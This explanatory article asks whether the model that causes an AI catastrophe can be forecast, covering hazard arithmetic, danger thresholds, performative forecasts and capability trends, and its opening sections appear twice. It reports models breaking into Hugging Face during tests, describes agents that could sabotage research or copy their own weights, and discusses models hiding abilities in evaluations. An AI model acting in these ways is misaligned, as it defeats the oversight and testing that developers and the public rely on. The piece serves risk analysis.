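# Can anyone forecast which AI model will cause a catastrophe, and what can be done instead?

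## What does it mean to forecast which AI model will cause a catastrophe?

A forecast of which AI model will cause a catastrophe attaches a probability to a particular future system, such as OpenAI's next release or the version of Google's Gemini after next. A catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Worries about losing control of machines go back to Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. They drew wide news coverage in September 2026, when researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said publicly that AI might kill off humanity within ten years. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says experts mostly worry that people will turn extremely powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it.

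People naturally ask which model will cause a catastrophe, since companies number their models and the public already talks about "the next one". Whether the question has a usable answer depends on what counts as the next model and what counts as causing a catastrophe, and neither is obvious from outside the industry.

### How developers build and release a frontier model

A frontier model is one whose general ability is at or near the highest reached so far. Developing one begins with pretraining, in which the developer feeds a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other material. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections, whenever the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds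 of thousands of specialized chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet much use as a product.

Post-training, which follows pretraining, turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on selected examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalizes others. The reward may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs or a sum is correct. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets its specification. Post-training takes less computing power than pretraining, but since January 2025 a growing share of the improvement in AI has come from it and from letting models work longer on each question. A developer can therefore make a model considerably more capable without training a new one from scratch.

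The developer then connects the model to other software, such as a chat window, filters that block harmful requests, and tools for browsing or running programs. Developers often use a model in their own work before releasing it to the public, and sometimes they never release it. This use is called internal deployment, and outsiders learn little about it. When a company releases a model, it usually keeps the weights on its own computers and sells access, which it can withdraw. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after that.

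### Why "generation" is a loose unit

A model generation is a new AI model, or family of models, that replaces a developer's earlier one. Developers number their models as they choose, and the numbers don't always follow the order of release across product lines. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) reported that Gemini 3.8 Flash, a small and fast model, came out three weeks after Gemini 3.7 Flash. The flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai had promised for June, had still not appeared in early September 2026. Google had reportedly discarded internal candidates for it because they did not improve enough on Flash, so those models never got a public number.

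Gemini 4 was no easier to identify in advance. In July, 9to5Google (2026) expected it in November or December, based on past releases, but it came sooner. By November 18 Google had released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests models. Neon scored one point higher than the model before it on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score. The software developer Simon Willison described on his blog a comparison slide that has three models under the heading "Gemini 4", with scores of 60, 61 and 54. A prediction in July that "Gemini 4" would be the dangerous model would therefore not have identified a single model.

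Anthropic, by contrast, uses two names for the same underlying model, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos goes to organizations that apply for access to do cybersecurity or biomedical work.

One possible fix is to count base models instead of product names. This has some merit, since the only precise thing Pichai told investors and reporters about Gemini 4 in July was that the next frontier would need much larger base models.

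## What does it mean to forecast which AI model will cause a catastrophe?

Forecasting which AI model will cause a catastrophe means estimating the probability that a particular future system will cause one, such as OpenAI's next release or the version of Google's Gemini after the coming one. A catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Worries about losing control of machines go back to Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. They drew wide news coverage in September 2026, when researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said publicly that AI might kill off humanity within ten years. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that experts mostly worry about people turning extremely powerful AI into a weapon or losing control of it.

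Asking which AI model will cause a catastrophe is natural, since companies number their models and the public already talks about "the next one". Whether the question has a usable answer depends on what counts as the next model and what it takes for a model to be the cause, neither of which is obvious to people outside the industry.

### How developers build and release a frontier model

A frontier model is a model at or near the highest general ability reached so far. Developers start building one with pretraining, in which they feed a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other material. An algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's internal connections, called its weights, whenever the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, says that pretraining takes weeks or months and uses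 tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet much use as a product.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on selected examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalizes others. The reward may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs or a sum is correct. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets its specification. Post-training takes less computing power than pretraining, but since January 2025 a growing share of the improvement in AI has come from it and from letting models work longer on each question. A developer can therefore make a model considerably more capable without training a new one from scratch.

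The developer then connects the model to other software, such as a chat window, filters that block harmful requests, and tools for browsing or running programs. The first users are often the company's own staff. A developer's use of a model in its own work is called internal deployment, and it frequently happens before the public release and sometimes without any release. Outsiders learn little about this period. When the company releases the model, it may keep the weights on its own computers and offer access, which it can withdraw. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after that.

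### Why "generation" is a loose unit

A model generation is a new AI model, or family of models, that replaces a developer's earlier one. Developers choose how to number their models, and a higher number in one product line can come out before a lower number in another. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) reported that Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash, a small and fast model, three weeks after Gemini 3.7 Flash. The flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai had promised for June, was still unreleased in early September. Google had reportedly built candidates for 3.5 Pro but discarded them without releasing them under any number, because they did not improve enough on Flash.

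Gemini 4 was also hard to pin down. In July, 9to5Google (2026) expected it in November or December, based on past releases, but it came sooner. By November 18, Google had released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests models. Neon scored one point higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on the firm's Intelligence Index. A comparison slide on software developer Simon Willison's blog lists three models under the heading "Gemini 4", with scores of 60, 61 and 54. A prediction in July that "Gemini 4" would be the dangerous model would therefore not have identified a single model.

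Anthropic, by contrast, gives one underlying model two names, Fable and Mythos, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos goes to organizations that apply for access to do cybersecurity or biomedical work.

One fix would be to count base models instead of product names. In July, Pichai said that the next frontier would need much larger base models, as quoted by 9to5Google, which suggests that a new base model is still a real step. But developers disclose little about how they build their best models, and counting base models would miss whatever post-training adds.

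Several companies are also developing models at once. Neon ranked third on its release, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so "the third model from now" could mean Google's third or the industry's third, and the industry's third may be only weeks away. This ambiguity also affects any number attached to a generation. The hazard per generation, for example, is the probability that a generation causes a catastrophe given that no earlier one did, and it has no settled meaning until someone specifies how much new ability a generation contains.

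### Four forecasts that people confuse

Someone who asks which model will be the dangerous one may want to know when an ability will appear, which model will have it first, which model will first be dangerous, or which model will actually do harm. Good evidence on one of these questions can be almost useless for answering another.

A forecast of when an ability will appear gives a date or a span of years and need not mention a model. For example, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to evaluate 24 risks from AI. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that the experts saw a one in five chance that within five years AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. The estimate does not specify a company or model version. It covers doing harm as well as having a capability,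 so it is not purely a forecast of ability.

A forecaster who wants to say which model will have an ability first must also predict the order in which developers will reach it. The forecasting company FutureSearch considered one such question, whether Gemini 4 would reach the top of the Artificial Analysis index. Google's best models were then about 15 points below the leaders, but two earlier Gemini models had taken first place at launch. This type of question is the most tractable of the four because anyone can settle it by checking a public leaderboard, but topping a leaderboard is very different from causing a catastrophe.

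A model is dangerous if it passes the danger threshold, the level of ability at which it could cause or enable a catastrophe if safeguards failed. A model can pass this threshold and never hurt anyone. Anthropic made this kind of judgment about a lesser harm in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), where it wrote that without safeguards people could misuse the model's abilities, for instance in cybersecurity, to cause serious damage. It therefore routed some requests to a weaker model and gave the less restricted version only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers.

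People disagree about such judgments even when the model already exists. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little catastrophic risk through automating research and development. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates frontier models, concluded in its original review that the report did not adequately support this claim. That criticism concerns the argument and doesn't settle whether the risk was low. If specialists with access to non-public material cannot agree about a finished model, we should have much less confidence in a judgment about one that nobody has trained yet.

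Which model will cause harm depends on all of this and on other factors, including who uses the model, what it can access, and whether its safeguards hold. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, during an internal test of hacking ability. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that Anthropic and Meta afterwards reported real-world intrusions by their own models during testing. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but a forecaster trying in June to identify the models behind the Hugging Face breach would have had to name more than one, including a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

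### Why misuse and loss of control point to different models

In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. They define misalignment as the system itself knowingly causing harm that the developer did not intend, which is usually where fears about loss of control begin. They also describe structural risks, in which harm arises from interactions among many people, organizations and AI systems, with no single system at fault, so no one model could be identified as the cause of such a catastrophe.

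In a case of misuse, the attacker picks the model and has no reason to pick the newest if an older one is good enough and easy to get. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. A company can maintain such safeguards on its own computers, but users can remove them more easily from an open-weight model and run it where nobody monitors them. The first model to cross a danger threshold might therefore stay well guarded, while an open model that reaches the same level later is used to cause the damage, possibly long after better models have replaced it. If someone stole the guarded model's weights, the same damage would be possible sooner.

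Loss of control, as the same experts define it, means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It requires sufficient ability, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a setting that gives the system the opportunity. That setting may be inside the company developing the system. In an essay on the limits of testing before release, METR warns that agents in internal use could sabotage further AI research, copy their weights off the company's hardware or win over human supporters, and that trouble could begin even during training. Loss of control may therefore start with a model the public has never heard of.

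The forecast also depends on how severe an event must be to count as a catastrophe. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, found no agreed definition of loss of control in the literature and proposed three degrees. A deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. A forecaster who counts bounded cases will tend to name an earlier model than one who counts only strict cases, even if both expect the same events.

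The two routes can overlap. A person could instruct a system to escape human control, and Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights.

### Who wants the answer, and for what decision

Developers have the most immediate use for a forecast. When a company decides whether to release a model, it can at least test that model for danger, but it has to make security decisions earlier. METR points out that training is harder to undo than release, because a company can withdraw a model from the public, but someone may steal the weights as long as they exist. METR therefore wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it and to avoid building models that their protections cannot handle. Shah and colleagues likewise propose using forecasts of when a model will reach a given threshold to schedule the preparation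 of protections. For these purposes, a company needs to know what its own next model will be able to do, not which of the world's models will cause a disaster.

Lawmakers have begun to ask for assessments too. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the critical incidents that frontier developers must identify and report, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to assess and reduce that risk. Regulators must decide which developers and models to cover, and when to act. Early rules may be ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed.

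A plan to keep building until the last safe model and then pause depends the most on forecasting. It works only if someone can identify the dangerous model before it is trained, and can do so for every developer that might build one first.

Most practical proposals don't require predicting which model will cause a catastrophe. Researchers extrapolate trends in measured ability to estimate when AI will reach a given level, without naming the model that will reach it. Developers and outside testers run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do as distinct from what it tends to do. These depend on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools or further training, because a weak effort can make a dangerous model look harmless. Another option is to estimate the risk for a year or for a company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*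 is an entity-based assessment, a periodic review of the risk from everything a company is running. It covered the internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI without waiting for a release. A threshold policy commits a developer to apply stated safeguards, or to stop, when a model reaches a stated limit, preferably one set a safety margin below the level thought dangerous. Pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI abilities without necessarily halting it, would give people more time to prepare, whichever model turned out to be dangerous.

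## Why is the specific model harder to predict than the overall danger?

To predict which AI model will cause a catastrophe over the next several years, a forecaster has to divide the overall chance of one among all the models released in that time, and most models get only a small share. Dividing it also requires knowledge that isn't needed to estimate the overall chance.

### How the risk divides among releases

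Number the coming generations 1, 2, 3 and so on, and write hₙ for the hazard of generation n, which is conditional on no earlier catastrophe. For generation n to be the one, every earlier generation must pass without a catastrophe and then n must cause one. The probability of that is

P(n) = hₙ × (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ₋₁)

The probability that any of the first n generations causes a catastrophe is 1 minus the chance that all of them pass safely:

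1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

Neither formula assumes that the generations are independent, because each hazard already takes the earlier clean record into account.

Suppose that each of 18 releases has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe if no earlier release has caused one. The chance that all 18 pass safely is 0.995^18, or about 0.914, so the total risk is about 8.6%. The chance that the first release causes the catastrophe is 0.5%. For the eighteenth it is slightly lower, 0.46%, because the other 17 must all have passed safely first. A forecaster could therefore be right to worry about a total risk of roughly one in twelve, even though any particular release almost certainly won't cause the catastrophe.

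Mistakes about timing also have little effect on the estimate of total risk. If a forecaster assigns a hazard of 0.5% to each of 18 releases, the hazards sum to 9% and the total risk is 8.6%. If the twelfth release actually carried the whole 9% and the others carried none, the total would be 9%. The forecaster would have been badly wrong about the twelfth release but almost right about the total. The economist Li Gan (2026) does the same calculation with months instead of releases in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%.

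The example assumes equal hazards, but the specific model would still be hard to predict if the hazard rose steeply as later models became more capable. If the hazard started at 0.1% and doubled with every release, and the forecaster somehow knew this, the tenth release would be the most likely to cause the catastrophe, with a chance of only about 29%.

In practice nobody knows each model's hazard. A forecaster might get a figure like 0.5% by listing the ways in which the reassuring case for the next model could be wrong. They may be at most 99.9% sure of each of four claims: that ability will follow its trend, that models aren't hiding abilities during tests, that the expected level of ability is too low for a takeover, and that the list has no gaps. Four doubts of 0.1% add up to about 0.4%. This total measures how much the forecaster trusts an argument, and the same doubts apply to the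 model after next, so it can't be used to single out either model.

### When nobody knows where the danger threshold lies

Hazards probably rise with ability, so a forecaster might hope to identify which release will pass the danger threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that ability is measured on a numerical scale like the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The best score rises 14 points a year, close to the index's measured growth, in six equal steps of 2.33 points. The forecaster's best guess for the danger threshold is 200, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 15 points.

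A release crosses the threshold if the threshold lies between the previous best score and the new one. The probability of falling in a narrow band under a bell curve is at most the band's width times the curve's peak height, which is about 0.4 divided by the standard deviation. With a band of 2.33 points and a standard deviation of 15, the probability for any one release is at most 0.4 × 2.33 ÷ 15, or about 6%. Cutting the standard deviation to 5 points would take a great deal of research and raise this maximum only to about 19%. To give one release a 50% chance, the forecaster would have to cut it to about 1.7 points, which is less than the distance between two releases.

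The same forecaster can be much more confident about longer periods. Starting from a score of 170, the chance that some release crosses the threshold within four years and four months is about 95%, even with the 15-point error. With the 5-point error, the forecaster could put an 84% chance on the crossing happening in the year when ability rises from 193 to 207.

The chance of naming the dangerous release depends on the size of each step between releases compared with the size of the forecast error. If developers made two big releases a year instead of six small ones, each would cover 7 points, and the highest possible chance of naming the right one would rise to 19%. Forecasters would know no more than before, and the chance would rise only because each release covered a wider range.

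These forecasts are made in advance, and someone who waits can do only somewhat better. If ability reaches 200 and the threshold clearly still lies ahead, the next release has about a 12% chance of crossing it. At 215, the chance is about 22%. It keeps rising because fewer possible values for the threshold remain, but even at 215 the next release will probably not cross it. In practice, the forecaster would rarely be sure that the threshold still lay ahead, since a model can cross it without harming anyone.

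### What else a forecaster would have to know

The threshold is one of several unknowns, and the easiest to put into a formula. A forecaster can roughly estimate a model's hazard by multiplying four probabilities: that the model is capable enough, that a person or the model itself attempts something catastrophic, that the safeguards fail, and that the attempt succeeds. If the forecaster knows each probability only to within a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about nine in either direction.

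Each kind of harm needs its own threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes deriving these thresholds from expected harm, which depends on the route to the harm and the conditions under which a developer releases the model. It proposes a minimum threshold for cyberattacks but acknowledges that important quantitative uncertainties remain. There is less data for biological weapons, and a key input, expert estimates of how much a model helps at each stage, is missing. In both cases, people can already describe the abilities that would be dangerous. A threshold for loss of control would be harder to set because the route to the harm is less clear.

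The size of the next step is also uncertain, as the seven-point spread among the Gemini 4 models showed. In the worked example, every step was the same size and known in advance. With real releases, a forecaster has to guess where the threshold is and which developer will make a large advance towards it. Developers can also make a model more capable after its release through further training or better tools.

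A model's tendencies matter most for loss of control, and ability scores don't measure them. Two models could have the same score while only one was inclined to escape supervision. Gan calls the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties are still unknown "step hazard". It depends on how much ability rises, not how fast.

"State hazard", by contrast, is the danger of having a model in use at all, and it builds up with every month of use. Gan takes this distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The hazard of a generation therefore depends partly on the release schedule. A model that its developer replaces after three weeks has little time to do harm. If its successor is delayed and the same model stays in service for a year, it has many more chances to do harm, so its hazard rises even though the model hasn't changed.

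Nobody can yet say how much safeguards will reduce these hazards because, according to Gan, nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes. In Gan's scenario, which rests on the judgments of a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, the danger of the final model is about 57 times the permitted monthly limit, so safety research would have to halve it almost six times. Using all of a company's computing power, this would take at least 17 months at the assumed productivity, and about 30 months if the research were only 57% as productive. A forecaster who was right about every ability in the scenario could therefore still be wrong about which model was dangerous, because safety research had gone better or worse than expected.

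Access can change after the forecast as well, if a developer opens a restricted model to everyone or a thief copies the weights.

Even if the forecaster knew all this, the outcome would still depend partly on chance. An attacker may make a mistake, or the police may happen to make an arrest in time. If two equally capable models are available, the attacker may use the one they already subscribe to.

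Engineers face the same difficulty with machines they understand far better. After the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. They disagreed this widely even though they could test the shuttle's parts separately and had a record of about 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 of which had failed. AI has no such record of catastrophes from which to calculate a rate.

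### How a published forecast changes the outcome

If a forecaster announced, with good evidence, that a particular company's next model would cause a catastrophe, the company might cancel the model, delay it or guard it more closely, and a government might forbid it. If those actions prevented the catastrophe, the forecast would turn out to be wrong because people had believed it.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change people's behaviour and so invalidate itself. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it continuously, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome. On a graph of the outcome against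 the forecast, with both running from 0 to 1, an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody warns the developer. When there is a warning, the developer takes precautions that remove one percentage point of real risk for every point of forecast risk. A forecast of 10% would then be correct, because the precautions would reduce the real risk from 20% to 10%.

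Now suppose the company cancels any model with a forecast risk above 5% and otherwise changes nothing. Any forecast above 5% is wrong because the model is cancelled and the real risk is zero, and any forecast of 5% or less is wrong because the model is released and the real risk is 20%. Decisions about AI models are often all-or-nothing like this, since a company either trains a model or doesn't. Keeping the forecast private doesn't help if the person who reads it is the one who decides.

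Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, illustrate the same problem with a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads governments to impose social distancing, which prevents the rise. When no forecast can be right, the problem is sometimes called the prophet's dilemma. They propose a conditional forecast, which gives a probability for each possible response. In the Covid-19 example, a forecaster could predict many cases without distancing and few with it. Climate scientists do this when they predict temperatures under several pollution scenarios. For AI, a forecaster could estimate the risk if a company releases a model with certain safeguards and the risk if it holds the model back.

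Boeken and colleagues prove that conditional forecasts work in general only when the forecast affects the outcome solely through the response it is conditioned on. A warning that also revealed to attackers which model to steal would violate this condition. In practice, once the company has chosen a response, only the forecast for that choice can be checked. If the company cancels the model, nobody finds out whether the warning was justified, and the forecaster gets no credit even if it was. Still, a conditional forecast is more useful to a developer or regulator than a model's name, because it bears directly on the decision they have to make.

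### Why a clean record proves little

No AI model has caused a catastrophe so far, but that record doesn't show that the next one won't. When an event has not occurred in n similar trials, statisticians put the 95% upper bound on its probability per trial at about 3/n. If each trial has probability p of going wrong, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

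After 18 clean releases, the bound is about 17% by this rule, or 15% by the exact calculation. The real hazard may be far lower, but the record alone can't show that. Establishing that the hazard is below 0.5% per release, the figure in the first example, would take about 600 clean releases, or a century at six a year. Even 100 clean releases would not rule out a hazard of 3% per release, which comes to a total risk of 42% over the next 18 releases.

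The rule is also optimistic, because it assumes that the trials are independent and alike. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) examines what happens when an assessor of safety-critical software doubts this. Confidence based on the assumption approaches certainty as failure-free tests accumulate. In a more cautious calculation that allows for the doubt, confidence starts out almost the same but grows more slowly, peaks and then falls towards zero. More good results can lower confidence because a very long clean run can also suggest that the tests are too similar, in which case they have checked much less than the same number of independent tests would.

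Part of an old safety record may still apply after a change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, estimate how much for a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and now has to drive in summer. They assume that an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, because difficult situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. They then find the lowest confidence in the car's summer safety that is consistent with the assessor's beliefs. In their numerical example, 1,000 failure-free winter situations count as much as about 120 summer ones, and additional winter driving adds less and less.

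That exchange rate applies to an unchanged car moving to easier conditions. A new AI model is a different system, which its developer has tried to make more capable than the last. An assessor has no obvious reason to be 90% confident that it is no more dangerous than the older models, so their record should count for less than the winter driving did.

If danger begins at a threshold, a record of harmless models is even weaker evidence. In the example with the threshold near 200, suppose every model up to a score of 170 has been harmless and the threshold is certain to be higher. This rules out only the small chance that it was below 170 and moves the forecaster's average estimate by less than one point. Feynman made a similar complaint about NASA, where officials accepted a risk because earlier flights had survived it. He compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot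 does little to show that the next is safe.

### Yudkowsky's argument from an unknown threshold

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, jokingly proposed a law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, he argues, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end, because nobody knows today's minimum. People would know the problem was getting worse, but they wouldn't know it had become an emergency until they had seen enough specifics, and by then the crisis would have arrived.

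Yudkowsky grants that the slope in the second example may be known, but denies that anyone knows where the threshold is. He applies the same reasoning to dates for human-level AI. A forecaster can plot the growth of computing power, but the date also depends on how quickly researchers learn to build minds, and on how much computing power a mind requires at each level of that knowledge. Without knowing both, a forecaster can't predict the date, however accurate the graph of computing power is.

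Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Ethics Unwrapped, an educational site at the University of Texas, quotes them as saying that "nobody knows what the point of no return is", nor when it will come. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the book's companion website, explains why smooth growth is not reassuring. In a nuclear reaction, adding a little uranium smoothly raises the average number of new neutrons per neutron from just below one, where the reaction dies out, to just above one, where it runs away. Similarly, a human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and otherwise much like it, but only humans have been to the moon.

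The fission analogy supports part of the argument by showing that a steady cause can have an abrupt effect. But physicists know that the critical value is one and can measure how close they are to it. The situation with AI is worse if a comparable number exists that nobody has identified, and better if there is no such number. The comparison with chimpanzees rests on a single case, and the website acknowledges that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, since AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start. It also says that the missing step could be a model three or four times larger, or a new design and a decade of research. That range is a reason to distrust anyone who predicts that the next model will be the catastrophic one, including anyone who bases the prediction on this argument.

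Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who debated Yudkowsky in 2021, expects progress to be more incremental. He thinks most measurable trends stay fairly straight, even when one predicts them in advance, and that a new ability usually appears in a crude and not very useful form before anyone makes it powerful. If that holds for dangerous abilities, models should produce small failures before large ones, such as botched attacks or clumsy attempts to evade their supervisors. People could infer from these failures that the threshold was getting close.

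Feynman's report gives this reply some support. He wrote that if the real chance of losing a shuttle was not tiny, flights should show troubles and near failures within a reasonable number of trials, and they did. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the rocket boosters on earlier flights. But officials took the survival of those flights as evidence of safety instead of treating the erosion as a warning. When the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in an experiment, they said they had a safety factor of three, although the designers had never intended the seals to erode.

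Smaller failures would reveal the threshold in AI only if they also came early enough. At 14 points a year, failures that began 20 points below the threshold would give 17 months of warning, and failures that began 5 points below it would give about four months. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning about a technology by scaling it up from learning by waiting, and note that some side effects become visible only after enough time has passed, whatever the scale. A developer that releases a stronger model every two months may have released two or three more before problems with an earlier one appear. New information can also make an incident that everyone dismissed look serious in retrospect.

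The reply works better for misuse than for loss of control. Would-be attackers who get too little help from a model will often fail in ways that investigators can see. But a model that could recognize its own weakness might have reason to wait, and to appear less capable in tests than it was. The small failures would then come from less cunning models, and might stop just as the danger grew. The reply works for loss of control only if future models don't behave this way, and nobody knows whether they will.

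The evidence so far can't settle the dispute, because both men expect trends to continue in the near term. Yudkowsky described his own scenario as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. Christiano offered to bet on almost any measurable trend and complained that Yudkowsky's view gave him too little to bet against. The complaint is fair, because evidence can't do much to support a theory in advance if the theory predicts surprise only at the end.

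Suppose, though, that Christiano is right and small failures narrow the error in the second example from 15 points to 5. The forecaster could then say with some confidence which year the dangerous model would be released, but the best guess about which release it would be would still be wrong about four times out of five.

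## How far ahead can the abilities of new models be predicted?

The example of a danger threshold near 200 assumed that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would keep rising by 14 points a year. Forecasters usually base such an assumption on a measure of ability that has followed a regular curve for several years, and they extend the curve. They do this with the ECI, the time horizon and pretraining loss. All three have changed pace at least once since 2024, and a change of pace can ruin a forecast that reaches more than a few months ahead.

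### One score from many benchmarks

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years. Early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly every question, and at both ends the score reveals little about which model is better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, gets around this with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. For any model and any question, the formula is

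chance of success = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, which is how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. With a = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model two units above it succeeds 88% of the time. A computer searches for the values of a, b and θ that best reproduce all the recorded results at once. The models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough to link them.

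Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this formula for a mathematics index based on individual questions. The ECI applies the same curve to scores on whole benchmarks. The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so 20 points separate two models released less than 14 months apart.

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has since risen in a nearly straight line by 14 points a year, while models without this kind of reasoning have gained 6 points a year. The slope depends on when it is measured. At the end of November 2026, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* put Epoch's figure for the frontier at 16.6 points a year. Rising from 170 to 200 takes about 26 months at 14 points a year and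 about 22 months at 16.6.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro 154 points in late 2025, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. That range is as wide as half a year of progress at 14 points a year, and about three times the step between releases in the earlier example. So even after a model comes out, a forecaster may not be able to tell whether it was ahead of the trend.

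### Ability in hours of human work

METR measures ability in human working time. People and models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long the people take. For each model it then fits a curve that starts near 100% success for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

In this formula, t is the time a person needs for the task, β is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. The formula has the same form as the one behind the ECI, but here a task's difficulty is based on how long people took, whereas Epoch infers it from how well models did.

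AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, uses the example of a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. This means that the model would finish about half of the tasks that take a person that long, if the tasks were like those in METR's collection. It doesn't mean that the model can work unattended for that long on any task.

The horizon of the best models has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That pace multiplies the horizon by 8 in one year and by 64 in two. If it continued from Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the horizon would reach about 39 hours in November 2026 and 309 hours, or nearly eight working weeks, in November 2027. METR has had to add much longer tasks to keep up, and Kinniment, Shetty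 and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities are getting harder to measure.

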